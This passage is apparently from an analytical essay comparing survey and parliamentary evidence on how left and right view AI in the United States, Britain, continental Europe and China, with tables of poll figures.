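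A few days later AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 2,140 adults whether AI was developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. The survey ran from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans chose "too fast".

A YouGov (2026) poll from May 9 to 11 had found a much smaller gap on nearly the same question. In that poll, 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. The Democratic share was almost identical in September, but the Republican share was 14 points lower.

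Republicans may have become more supportive of faster AI development over the summer, as Trump argued against slowing down, but the polls' samples also differed. YouGov recruits volunteers, while NORC draws its panel at random. In YouGov's poll, 2% of respondents said AI was moving too slowly, compared with 8% in AP-NORC's, so the AP-NORC sample was more favorable to speed overall. The same pollster would need to ask the question twice to show a real change.

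| Poll | Dates | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Bishop | June 9–15, 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Eom and colleagues | October 7–16, 2025 | AI will be risky for society (top two answers) | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19–23, 2026 | Very concerned about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
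| YouGov | May 9–11, 2026 | AI is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| YouGov | September 18–21, 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Labow | September 24–28, 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |

In the Axios Harris poll published in May 2026, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats. This doesn't show how much either group likes AI, since someone who went from hating it to disliking it could also report a more positive opinion. In the same poll, 40% of Democrats expected AI to harm their own career opportunities and wages, compared with 32% of Republicans.

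Views of the companies have also divided. OpenAI's Axios Harris reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 but 12 points higher in 2026. The gap was only one point for Anthropic, which had quarreled with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models. The division is therefore at least partly about particular companies and their politics, and people may dislike OpenAI without thinking its products are bad.

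Pew found a similar change in confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. The parties did not differ meaningfully in 2024, but when Pew surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans weren't confident (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

Confidence in the government changed even more. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence that it would regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, after Republicans had regained the White House, the share had fallen to 61% among Republicans and risen to 74% among Democrats.

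### Where the parties still agree

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important goal in the government's approach to AI. About as many said the same about protecting workers. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave each answer.

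This agreement is real but easy to overrate, because hardly anyone would call human control of AI unimportant, and respondents weren't asked what they would give up for it. The parties disagreed more about goals that can conflict with one another. Democrats gave more weight to limiting environmental harm, and Republicans to economic growth and competing with China.

The parties' agreement on innovation is more surprising. Democrats and Republicans called promoting it highly important at similar rates, even though only about half of adults gave that answer, which left plenty of room for a gap. If one party's supporters simply disliked new technology, they would presumably have given that answer less often.

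In September the Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Nationally, 86% were in favor and 9% were opposed. Even if every opponent were a Republican, they would be a minority of the party.

Republicans may be less worried about AI than Democrats are, but most of them do not oppose rules for it, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) also found earlier in the year.

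### Do Democrats think AI is less capable?

None of these questions measures what people think AI can do. Pollsters rarely ask about that, and even more rarely publish the answers by party. There is little evidence, and the most useful part is more than a year old.

The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults from September 29 to October 5, 2025, for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. The survey described two kinds of future system. "Expert-level AI" would pursue complex goals on its own and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks. "Superhuman AI" would significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks.

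In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 73% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans expected expert-level AI to be developed, and 65% and 67%, respectively, expected superhuman AI. Independents were more likely than either party to expect each. Slightly more Democrats than Republicans (27% against 22%) thought superhuman AI would be prevented, but that answer includes people who expect the government to stop it, so it doesn't only measure doubt that superhuman AI can be built.

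The descriptions may have pushed the numbers up. Before answering, people read that several large companies were working toward these systems, and that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. But the descriptions would have hidden a real gap between the parties only if they persuaded Democrats more than Republicans.

The parties did differ in how ready they were to let companies go ahead. About 17% of adults thought companies should develop expert-level AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and this group leaned Republican. The two parties could therefore agree about what to expect from AI and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

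Bryson Gillette also tested what people knew about current AI. The test included tasks that AI could already do, such as translating accurately and deceiving humans, and tasks the firm considered beyond it, such as feeling genuine emotions and running a successful company. About 15% of people got seven or fewer answers right, and this group leaned Republican.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean someone underestimates AI. A person who thought AI could do everything would also lose points, and some answers the firm marked correct in 2025 may no longer be correct. Even so, the result doesn't fit the idea that Democrats are unusually ignorant of what AI can do.

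The best evidence on the other side is a July 2026 YouGov survey that asked 1,110 adult citizens to compare AI with public figures. Republicans usually rated AI more highly than Democrats did. But even among Democrats, those who said AI was better at thinking outnumbered those who said it was worse for every person on the list except Barack Obama, Neil deGrasse Tyson and Bill Gates.

Political dislike affected these comparisons. YouGov also asked whether AI thinks better than Democrats and better than Republicans, and supporters of each party were much more likely to rate it above the other party than above their own. Experience with AI may matter too. Republicans were more likely to use it, and people who used it a lot were more likely to say it beat humans at factual questions, complex reasoning and creative work. A modest Republican lead could arise because using AI persuades people that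 it works, or because people who already think it works use it more.

Quinnipiac's March poll offers an indirect check. Asked how often they could trust information from AI, 20% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans said most or almost all of the time, while about 28% of each party said hardly ever. Doubts about the accuracy of chatbots are common, but Democrats don't seem to have more of them than Republicans.

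In the same poll, 58% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans said AI was developing faster than they had expected, while only 6% and 7% said it was developing more slowly. The difference between the parties could be due to chance. But if many Democrats believed AI had stalled, more than 6% should have said it was developing more slowly than they expected, unless they had expected almost no progress.

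Some promising poll questions have no published results by party. YouGov (2026) found in February that 54% of Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI, while 22% thought the amount was right and 4% too little. This is probably the closest pollsters have come to asking about an AI bubble. But people could answer "too much" because they think the money is wasted or because they think it is paying for something dangerous, and a party breakdown alone wouldn't separate the two groups.

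Gallup (2026) found that Americans increasingly saw AI as comparable to people, though not as better. In the Wisconsin survey, 49% agreed that generative AI could produce reliable content, but only 22% thought it could make the right decisions without human supervision. Enough Americans therefore doubt AI's capabilities that a party gap would show up if there were one. Someone with the raw data could quickly check for one.

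### Doubt or fear?

Democrats' worries also give some idea of what they think AI can do. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI could wipe out the human race, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, so almost the whole gap came from liberals becoming more worried.

A 19-point rise in liberals' concern about AI ending humanity would be very strange if liberals were also coming to believe that AI doesn't work. People who think of AI as elaborate autocomplete don't usually expect it to end humanity. But people can be concerned about something without thinking it likely, and some may fear that governments will put unreliable software in charge of weapons.

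Part of this may be a general anxiety about technology. In another YouGov poll, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said they were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The question didn't name AI. That nine-point gap is about half the size of the one between liberals and conservatives on AI, although one poll groups people by party and the other by ideology.

Concern about human survival also extends beyond the left. Quinnipiac reported in September that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The 73% figure is far larger than the share of Americans who are Democrats. But the question was only about what AI "could potentially" do, which makes it easier to say yes to than a question about AI ending humanity.

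When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. A Democrat who distrusts AI companies and the Trump administration has obvious reasons to choose the first answer. People who give that answer still fear a powerful technology, because AI that couldn't do much would be of little use for harming humanity.

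Fear of losing work is harder to interpret. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running the highway around the clock. He expects them to be able to do his job. But a worker could also expect to lose a job to software that does it badly, as in the invented country of Veria. The Democrats who told Axios Harris that AI would harm their careers may therefore believe either that it can do their jobs well or that it will replace them despite doing the work badly.

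People who know more about AI also seem to fear it more. Among Bryson Gillette's high scorers, 77% expected superhuman AI, and 79% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop it. Among low scorers, the figures were 54% and 48%. In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to say they knew a great deal or a good amount (49% to 36%).

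Self-rated knowledge is a poor guide, however. Bryson Gillette found that people who called themselves advanced or expert users tended to have views similar to those of people who did badly on its test. The test scores are better evidence. They show that knowledge and fear go together across the whole public, but not that knowledge explains why Democrats are more afraid.

This evidence suggests that Democrats worry about AI much more because they fear its power than because they doubt it. The United States doesn't quite match either of the invented countries, since its left seems to expect about as much from AI as its right does but is more alarmed. A good poll asking voters what AI can do now, with results by party, could change that judgment. The data showing the closest match between the parties are from October 2025, before most of the gap in concern appeared.

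The magazine writers whom Kagan-Kans criticized may therefore be unusual even on their own side. Democrats have become the party more likely to say that AI is moving too fast. If the writers' view had spread widely among Democratic voters, more of those voters should be telling pollsters that AI is progressing slowly and that talk of extinction is silly.

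## Does the pattern hold in Britain and continental Europe?

In Britain, people on the left view AI a little less favourably than people on the right do. The gap almost disappears for general-purpose language models and is widest for AI that helps decide who gets welfare benefits. On the continent, there is less evidence on how left and right differ, and some of it shows the opposite of the American pattern.

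### Eight uses of AI in Britain

The most detailed British evidence comes from the British Social Attitudes report of July 2025. Sippy and colleagues compared how the left-wing and right-wing thirds of their sample, about 1,080 people each, viewed eight uses of AI. They calculated a net benefit score by subtracting concern from benefit, so someone who finds a use fairly beneficial but is very concerned about it scores −1.

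| Average net benefit score | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer risk from scans | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Large language models | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Judging who will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Robotic care assistants | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Deciding who is eligible for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
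| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

The right scored higher than the left for every use except driverless cars, but the gap is large only for welfare, facial recognition and loans. In these cases the state, the police or a bank uses AI to judge people who may find the decision hard to contest. For large language models, which left-wing American magazines dismiss as autocomplete, the gap is 0.1, and even the left sees slightly more benefit than cause for concern.

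A person who finds a use very beneficial and very worrying gets a score of zero, and so does a person who finds it neither. When Sippy and colleagues looked at the two answers separately, the left and right saw similar benefits in most uses, but the left was more concerned. People who thought the technology didn't work would presumably have seen less benefit in it.

On policing, people's views about order and obedience mattered more than their economic views. Authoritarians scored 0.9 points higher than libertarians on facial recognition, the biggest gap in the table. Libertarians scored higher on driverless cars, perhaps because they see them as one more choice, while authoritarians see them as a source of disorder on the roads.

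Sippy and colleagues tested whether right-wing people like AI more only because they are richer or older. They used regressions, which estimate how much each trait matters when the others stay the same. After they controlled for ethnicity, digital skills, income, age and education, left-right position still mattered for every use except driverless cars. Each one-point step to the right was associated with a 0.32 increase in the welfare score, about the same as having a monthly household income above £1,500 (0.35). For language models, the same step was associated with an increase of only 0.11, compared with 0.30 for having basic digital skills.

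Politics, income and the other traits together explained 16% of the variation in scores for facial recognition, but only 4% for language models and 1% for mental health chatbots. They therefore barely help predict what someone thinks of a chatbot.

Britain also offers a test of the governing-party hypothesis, which holds that people view AI more favorably when their own side governs. Labour, the main center-left party, took office in July 2024, and in 2025 the government was calling AI "a golden opportunity". If the hypothesis were right, the British left should have been friendlier to AI than the right, but it wasn't. The test is weak, though, because the survey sorted people by economic views instead of party, and many people on the economic left don't like Labour. The government's most enthusiastic statements may also have come too late to affect the answers.

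### Does the British left think AI works?

For each use of AI, Sippy and colleagues had respondents pick from a list of possible benefits and a list of possible concerns. They didn't ask directly what AI can do, but some of the items come close to measuring beliefs about its capability.

| Share choosing each answer (left / right) | Worried about inaccuracy | Expects more speed or efficiency | Worried about job losses |
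|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer risk | 25% / 23% | 85% / 85% | not on the list |
| Facial recognition | 63% / 45% | 87% / 90% | 46% / 37% |
| Large language models | not on the list | 57% / 56% | 48% / 37% |
| Loan repayment | 30% / 22% | 56% / 61% | 46% / 37% |
| Robotic care assistants | 44% / 41% | 50% / 48% | 62% / 44% |
| Welfare eligibility | 43% / 28% | 49% / 55% | 50% / 38% |
| Mental health chatbots | 51% / 46% | 52% / 50% | 47% / 32% |
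| Driverless cars | 46% / 40% | 35% / 30% | 60% / 47% |

The left was more worried about inaccuracy in every case, which gives some support to the idea that it considers AI unreliable. But the gap was 18 points for facial recognition and 15 for welfare, and only two for cancer scans, where an inaccurate program would be useless or harmful. A general belief that AI is unreliable should have produced a large gap there too.

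The wording explains part of the gap on policing. The item was about innocent people being wrongly accused "if it makes a mistake", so it measures how much people mind mistakes as well as how often they expect them. A left-wing respondent could think facial recognition is usually right and still worry about the people it misidentifies.

The left and right differed little on whether AI would make things faster or more efficient. They were equally likely to expect this of cancer detection, language models, care robots and mental health chatbots, and the left was slightly more likely to expect it of driverless cars. The right was more likely to expect it of AI used for welfare and loans, but only by five or six points.

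In these answers, the British left resembles Norland's left more than Veria's. Similar shares of the left and right expect language models to speed things up, but 48% of the left worries that they will eliminate jobs, compared with 37% of the right. For care robots, the gap in worry about jobs widens to 18 points. The left seems to expect roughly the same capabilities from the technology as the right does, but to worry more about who will be harmed.

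The left does have one doubt about AI's performance that the right mostly lacks, which is whether it works equally well for everyone. On cancer detection, 27% of the left and 17% of the right worried that the technology would be less effective for some groups. On welfare, 23% of the left and 8% of the right worried about discrimination. Someone with this concern doubts that AI is fair, but may still think it very capable with patients like those it was trained on.

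The list for language models had no item about inaccuracy or discrimination. Language models are at the center of the argument about chatbots, and a question about false answers would have been more useful for them than for the other technologies.

The British left and right nearly agree on rules for AI. When asked what would make them more comfortable with AI, 76% of the left and 70% of the right chose laws that prohibit some uses and guide the rest. Smaller majorities, 58% of the left and 55% of the right, chose approval by a government regulator. Sippy and colleagues found these differences statistically significant after controlling for other traits, but income and digital skills mattered more. In their review of international research, Biały and colleagues describe a sharper split, with the left favoring government oversight and the right preferring that industry regulate itself.

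The gap between libertarians and authoritarians was wider and, surprisingly, libertarians were more likely to choose laws (77% versus 67%). People who care about personal freedom may see AI laws as limits on the police and the benefits office. People who dislike AI too much for any law to help had no reason to choose any of the safeguards, so the question probably undercounts support for strict rules among AI's strongest opponents.

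### Is left-wing hostility to AI "Anglo-American"?

The pollster Mandate asked nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven continental countries about AI. According to a commentary on the results in Social Europe, a politics magazine, hostility to AI on the left is "distinctly Anglo-American". In the United States and Britain, majorities of progressive voters, as high as 57%, said AI was harmful. Comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly gave positive or neutral answers.

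Combining positive with neutral answers may make the continental left look friendlier to AI than it is. If 40% of Polish progressives thought AI harmful, 40% were neutral and 20% thought it beneficial, positive and neutral answers would together make up 60%, even though critics outnumbered enthusiasts two to one. Positive and neutral answers may also be the majority in Britain as a whole, where 46% of people said AI's effects on society were already negative.

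The 57% figure is also less dramatic next to the national averages. Half of Americans gave a negative answer, so American progressives were at most seven points above their country's average, and British progressives were at most 11 points above theirs. Calculating an ideological gap would require figures for conservatives, which Social Europe does not provide. It also omits the date of Mandate's survey and the parties Mandate counted as progressive.

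The evidence for differences between countries is stronger. Across continental Europe, 35% of people said AI was already harming society, well below the American and British figures. But Social Europe also reports that 41% of Germans, 43% of Poles, 44% of the French and 45% of Italians and Hungarians were neutral or didn't know. With so many people having no settled view, it is hard to call a country's left friendly to AI.

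YouGov's August 2025 survey of nine countries casts doubt on Social Europe's interpretation that Europeans have yet to make up their minds about AI, while Americans and Britons already have. In every country, including the United States and Britain, between 33% and 40% of people said their view of AI was neither positive nor negative. Neutral answers are common in all of them, so they can't explain much of the difference. Mandate's totals are larger because they also include people who said they didn't know.

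The term "Anglo-American" is also too narrow for the YouGov data, because Canadians and Australians were pessimistic too. Only 25% to 28% of people in the four English-speaking countries expected AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 42% in Denmark and 49% in Spain. YouGov therefore describes the divide as one between English-speaking countries and Western Europe.

Even that description fits France poorly. Researchers at YouGov (English, Posthofen and colleagues) analyzed surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, most of them from September and December 2025. Each country's net score is the share of people who saw a positive effect minus the share who saw a negative one. On AI's effect on society, France scored −13 and Canada −2. On the economy, France scored −14, the lowest of all, while Canada scored +7. France's scores are closer to Britain's than to Spain's, which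 were +20 on society and +18 on the economy.

France also doesn't fit the explanation that politicians shape national attitudes toward AI. At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, the centrist president Emmanuel Macron argued for less regulation and more investment, saying that Europe had "to resynchronise with the rest of the world". Later that year, YouGov found that 44% of French people expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 31% a positive one, the most negative result among the seven EU countries it surveyed.

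Social Europe suggests that Europeans are calmer because AI has harmed them less so far. European companies aren't leading the race to build the strongest models, and the continent hasn't seen many layoffs that people blame on AI. Data centers also bother Europeans less. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said one next door would be bad news, about two to three times the share in the European countries. If this explanation is right, the continental left may be a few years behind the American left and could turn against AI when the data centers and layoffs arrive.

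English and colleagues also think opinion in English-speaking countries may be an early warning for the EU, based on a general impression that social change tends to reach the continent later. The guess is reasonable, but someone could as easily argue that Spaniards will stay positive about AI because they already use it a great deal and like it.

### Who uses AI, and what do they want from it?

English and colleagues found little sign that right-wing voters in Europe use AI more than left-wing voters. Higher use on the right would be expected if the right believed in AI's usefulness and the left doubted it, but the clearest differences pointed the other way. Among supporters of the German Greens, 30% said they never used AI for work, compared with 45% of Germans overall. Supporters of Vox in Spain and Brothers of Italy, two parties of the nationalist right, were more likely than other voters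 to say they never used it, as were people who had voted for Marine Le Pen over Macron in 2022 and supporters of Geert Wilders's Freedom Party in the Netherlands.

Age may account for some of this, since German Green supporters are younger than average and Wilders's supporters are older. In Britain, where the sample was large enough to control for age, education, class and employment, supporters of the Conservatives and Reform UK were as likely as others to use AI every week. In the United States, by contrast, Republicans were the heavier users in YouGov's July 2026 poll.

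Using AI is only a rough sign of believing in it, because employees may have to use programs they think are useless, and a retired person may admire AI without needing it. Still, people rarely keep using a tool in their free time if it doesn't work. Only 25% of German Green supporters said they never used AI in their personal lives, so it's unlikely that many of them think it is worthless.

In Britain, 65% of people say they know a great deal or a fair amount about AI, but only 23% use it weekly in their personal lives. English and colleagues conclude that the rest are actively rejecting it. That conclusion is too strong, because people often overrate their own knowledge, as the American quiz results suggested, and many non-users may just have no use for a chatbot.

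*The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 preprint on Western Europe, reports that workers whose jobs AI affects most tend to expect higher productivity and better pay from it. If they think they will gain, they have less reason to want redistribution or to vote for parties that promise it. Optimism about AI could therefore push people to the right, in which case a survey would find the left more worried about AI even if left-wing values had no effect on people's views of it.

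*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* compares Germany and the United States using the same questions in both countries. In March 2024, 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans rated how important four features were when choosing an AI service, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The features were accurate and reliable results, safeguards against harmful content, efforts to reduce bias, and the promotion of positive social values.

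Americans rated accuracy highest, with an average of 6.0, while Germans rated safety highest, with 5.3. Americans rated accuracy, safety and reducing bias higher than Germans did, but the two countries barely differed on promoting social values. In both countries, people further left cared more about accuracy, safety and reducing bias than people further right. This shared pattern favors the universal hypothesis over the local one, at least on what people want AI companies to do.

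Supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats rated all four features as more important than other people in their countries did. The party difference on reducing bias was larger in Germany than in the United States, which would be surprising if American politics were what divides people over AI. But Democrats, including people who lean toward the party, made up 47% of the American sample, while Greens made up 15% of the German one. A small party with firm views on discrimination will naturally differ more from the rest of the population than a party that includes about half of it.

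The main analysis also put all other Germans, from supporters of the Left Party to those of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD), into a single comparison group, so it couldn't show whether supporters of those parties differed from one another.

The four ratings don't measure whether people think AI is capable. Someone may rate accuracy as very important because chatbots keep making mistakes, or because they rely on chatbots and find them usually right. But left-wing Germans and Americans demanded more of AI, which is evidence against one version of the claim about left and right, that left-wing people think AI is too silly to bother with.

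### What politicians say

Ideology shapes what politicians say about AI more clearly than it shapes what voters think. *Political Ideology, Artificial Intelligence (AI), and Labor Markets* (Hunter, 2026) analyzes interviews, speeches and debates by party members in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, from 2016 to 2025. Ideology significantly affected how concerned they were about AI causing job losses and whether they wanted government rules to protect workers. The paper also examines their views on education and training, but the abstract mentions no effect of ideology on those views.

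In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments, 20 of them in Europe, between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for words related to AI and automation, then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 speeches that connected the technology to work. They also used the model to record whether each speech described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done. They didn't tell it the speaker's party family. The model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was about AI and work in 97.8% of 538 test cases.

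Chueri and Törnberg grouped parties into seven families, including the radical left (parties to the left of the social democrats, such as Germany's Left Party) and the radical right (nationalist, anti-immigration parties, such as France's National Rally).

| Party family | How it describes AI's effect on work | What it mostly proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | Threat in about 90% of speeches, opportunity in under a third | Regulation and restriction |
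| Greens | More often a threat | Regulation and support for adoption, about equally |
| Social democrats | Threat and opportunity about equally | Support for adoption |
| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | Opportunity in 80–86%, threat in around a third | Support for adoption |

The percentages cover speeches that took a clear view, and a speech could describe AI as both a threat and an opportunity.

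The order from left to right is almost exactly what the universal hypothesis predicts, and the gap between the two ends is far bigger than any in the British survey. Some difference is normal because politicians, unlike voters, have to take sides. There is also a big division within the left. The radical left fears AI, but social democrats, the largest left-wing party in many European countries, sound about as hopeful as worried and more often want to speed AI up than hold it back.

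Radical-right leaders have, surprisingly, not campaigned against AI, even though earlier research linked the risk of losing work to automation with support for their parties. They mostly talk about national competitiveness and the danger of falling behind, as conservatives do. Steve Bannon's attacks on the AI industry seem to have few imitators among radical-right members of parliament. Europeans who back right-wing populist parties also have more trust in the United States to regulate AI than other Europeans do, according to IT-Online's summary of a Pew report.

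Radical-right politicians are more enthusiastic about AI than their voters seem to be. Supporters of Vox and Brothers of Italy are more likely than other voters in their countries never to use it. If voters took their opinions about AI from party leaders, they would probably be more enthusiastic, though they may approve of AI as national policy and have no interest in using it themselves.

National debates don't always match public opinion. According to Chueri and Törnberg, Spain and Italy were among the countries where politicians most often described AI as a threat to work, while German politicians leaned strongly toward opportunity. Yet when YouGov asked about AI's effect so far on job security, the public's view was slightly positive on balance in Spain (+10) and Italy (+6), compared with −56 in Britain. Spaniards and Italians were less hopeful about the future. In all nine countries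 surveyed, far more people expected AI to destroy jobs on balance than to create them. Most people don't follow parliamentary debates, and even in 2026 less than 1% of speeches were about AI and work.

Government parties were also more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to want more of it, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for party family, country and year. This supports the governing-party hypothesis among politicians, which makes sense because ministers have to defend the AI projects they fund. It doesn't show that the people who voted for them feel the same way.

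On policy, parliaments as a whole are more eager about AI than the public. Of the proposals in the speeches, 55% supported adoption and investment, 22% regulation and restriction, 21% training, and 2% compensation for people who lose out. Training was about equally popular across party families. When English and colleagues asked people to choose between effective regulation, even if it slowed AI down, and free development with less regulation, majorities in every country chose regulation. The share ranged from 55% in Romania to 78% in Britain, where only 8% wanted free development. However, politicians may support investment in one speech and regulation in another, and Chueri and Törnberg counted only speeches about work.

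### Do any European parties doubt that AI works?

None of this research counted politicians who think AI is overrated. Chueri and Törnberg sorted speeches into two categories, threat and opportunity, and a speech arguing that chatbots are unreliable and that employers are wasting money on them fits neither well. If the speaker added that bad software would make jobs worse, the speech would count as a threat, along with speeches warning that excellent software will replace workers.

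The proposals give a hint about which belief is more common. Chueri and Törnberg's category of regulation and restriction includes taxes on robots, which are meant to discourage companies from replacing workers. A robot tax makes the most sense to someone who thinks robots can do the work. The category also includes limits on workplace surveillance and a bigger say for employees in how companies use algorithms, which a politician might want whether or not the software works well. In Germany, green and left-wing members of parliament have asked for workers to have a right to an explanation and to human oversight when software makes decisions about them. These rights would protect workers from software that makes mistakes and from software that is very good at monitoring them.

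The averages also don't show individual parties' views. A typical radical-left speech warns about AI's effect on workers, but we can't tell from that whether France Unbowed and Germany's Left Party agree about how powerful the technology is, or whether Reform UK and the AfD do. A separate category for speeches that call AI unreliable or overhyped would help. Chueri and Törnberg kept a short English summary of what each speech said about AI and work, so they could start by checking the radical-left ones.

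## Do left and right mean anything for AI attitudes in China?

"Left" and "right" describe political disagreements in China poorly, and the country has no competing parties whose voters or speeches researchers could compare. Nobody seems to have published a survey that relates Chinese views of AI to the country's main ideological divisions. The closest evidence is about trust in the government.

### What the two words mean

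The Chinese left (*zuopai*) wants the state to control more of the economy. It includes Maoists, who dislike the market reforms that followed Mao Zedong's death in 1976, and New Left intellectuals, who criticize what those reforms did to workers, pensioners and peasants. The right (*youpai*) wants freer markets, and its liberals also want stronger individual rights and competitive elections.

In *China's Ideological Spectrum*, Pan and Xu studied which of these views go together. They used the Chinese Political Compass, an online quiz that students and researchers at Peking University created in 2007. Between 2012 and 2014, 460,532 people completed it, rating 50 statements on subjects such as multiparty elections, house prices, Confucianism and national unity.

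People who preferred authoritarian rule also tended to favor state intervention in the economy, nationalism and traditional social values. People who preferred democracy tended to favor markets and sexual freedom, and were less nationalistic. The Chinese left therefore combines economic views that Americans associate with socialists and social views they associate with conservatives. Liberal, pro-market views were more common among richer and better-educated people.

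These clusters are loose. Guessing each person's answers from the average answer would be right 61% of the time. Knowing where the person stands on the main dimension raises that to 69%, and using three dimensions raises it to 73%. In the United States, a single dimension correctly predicts about 79% of answers to policy questions.

The quiz attracted mostly young men, and 21% of respondents were in Beijing. Pan and Xu partly corrected for this by drawing a sample of 10,000 responses that matched China's urban population by age, gender and province. They also checked their findings on education and income against a nationally representative survey. Stanford SCCEI's *Is there a Political “Left” or “Right” in China?*, a summary of their research, adds that the clusters have been stable over time and don't separate the government's supporters from its opponents.

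Asking Chinese people to place themselves on the left or right is a poor way to measure their ideology. In *Categorical Confusion* (2022), the political scientist Jason Wu used two national surveys and found that many people would choose a position, but the labels had no consistent policy meaning. In The China Project's *Political ideology in China, explained by Jason Wu*, he describes people who said they were on the right and placed the Communist Party there too. He thinks most of them had swapped the two words. Chen surveyed 509 people in mainland China and found that they had some understanding of left and right but mostly placed themselves in the center.

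Knowing more about politics doesn't necessarily make people's views more consistent either. In a 2015 survey of Chinese cities, Wu and Meng Tianguang found that better-informed people's opinions fitted a single ideological scale less well, the opposite of the American pattern. Wu suggests that the party censors sensitive subjects but doesn't give the public a full set of positions on ordinary policies such as the minimum wage. If informed people don't see the minimum wage as a left-right issue, they may not see AI as one either.

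Even intellectuals who use the labels carefully don't always share the views of their Western namesakes. On Reading the China Dream, a website that translates Chinese writers, the legal scholar Zhang Qianfan describes Chinese liberals who embraced American religious conservatism. He calls the apparent match between left and right in China and the West a "transatlantic misunderstanding".

This makes the universal hypothesis, that left-wing and right-wing values themselves shape views of AI, hard to apply. If concern about inequality turns people against AI, the Chinese left should be more worried. But its members are also more nationalistic, and AI is a source of national pride. A Chinese liberal might admire the private companies that build AI and fear what the police will do with it. Pan and Xu's data can't show which of these considerations matters most, because the quiz had no questions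 about AI.

### What Chinese people tell pollsters about AI

Chinese respondents are among the most positive about AI in the world. The Star's *Where are China's AI doomers?* (2026) cites a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, and the magazine Asterisk gives further results from KPMG's research with the University of Queensland. openDemocracy's *Understanding China's pragmatic AI optimism* cites a Stanford study, and Semafor's *China's trust of AI is higher than the US'* (2025) reports a survey by the public relations firm Edelman.

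| Answer counted | China | United States | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits outweigh its risks (KPMG) | 69% | 35% | The Star |
| AI is more beneficial than harmful (Stanford AI Index) | over 85% | under 45% | Asterisk |
| Excited about AI (Stanford) | 84% | 38% | openDemocracy |
| Intentionally uses AI (Queensland and KPMG) | 88% | 48% | Asterisk |
| Embraces greater use of AI (Edelman) | 54% | 17% | Semafor |

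Most of these questions measure how people evaluate or use AI. Edelman's survey comes closer to measuring beliefs about capability, because it asked whether AI could help solve climate change, mental illness and poverty. Chinese respondents were also more likely than Western ones to believe it could. But someone could doubt this because they think AI is weak or that governments won't use it for those purposes.

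Students at China's top universities are optimistic too. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities that April. Eighty percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm to society, and 7.5% disagreed. Their biggest worry was surveillance, followed by misinformation and existential risk. These students are a tiny elite, but their views are relevant because some of them will go on to build or regulate AI.

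Chinese people are optimistic about AI but still want it regulated. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI requires regulation, China's average was 5.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, the highest of the seven countries they surveyed. Chinese respondents also had the strongest preference for rules written by governments rather than technology companies, and they preferred national rules to international ones. Their preference for safety over innovation was so weak that it could have been due to chance.

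The Chinese answers on regulation were also unusually similar. Their standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around the average, was 1.00, compared with 1.44 to 1.97 in the other six countries. That leaves less disagreement that ideology could explain. Chinese people may agree more about regulation, or they may simply avoid the ends of the scale.

Including the people missing from these surveys could change the results. Of the 2,036 Chinese respondents Lundgren and Tallberg recruited from an online panel, 46% had a high level of education and only 11% had a low income. The survey company weighted the answers by age, gender and education, but not by whether people lived in a city or a village. According to openDemocracy, about 451 million Chinese people live in rural areas, where they have less access to good education and health care. They may have more to gain from a medical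 chatbot than people in Shanghai, or less reason to think AI is meant for them.

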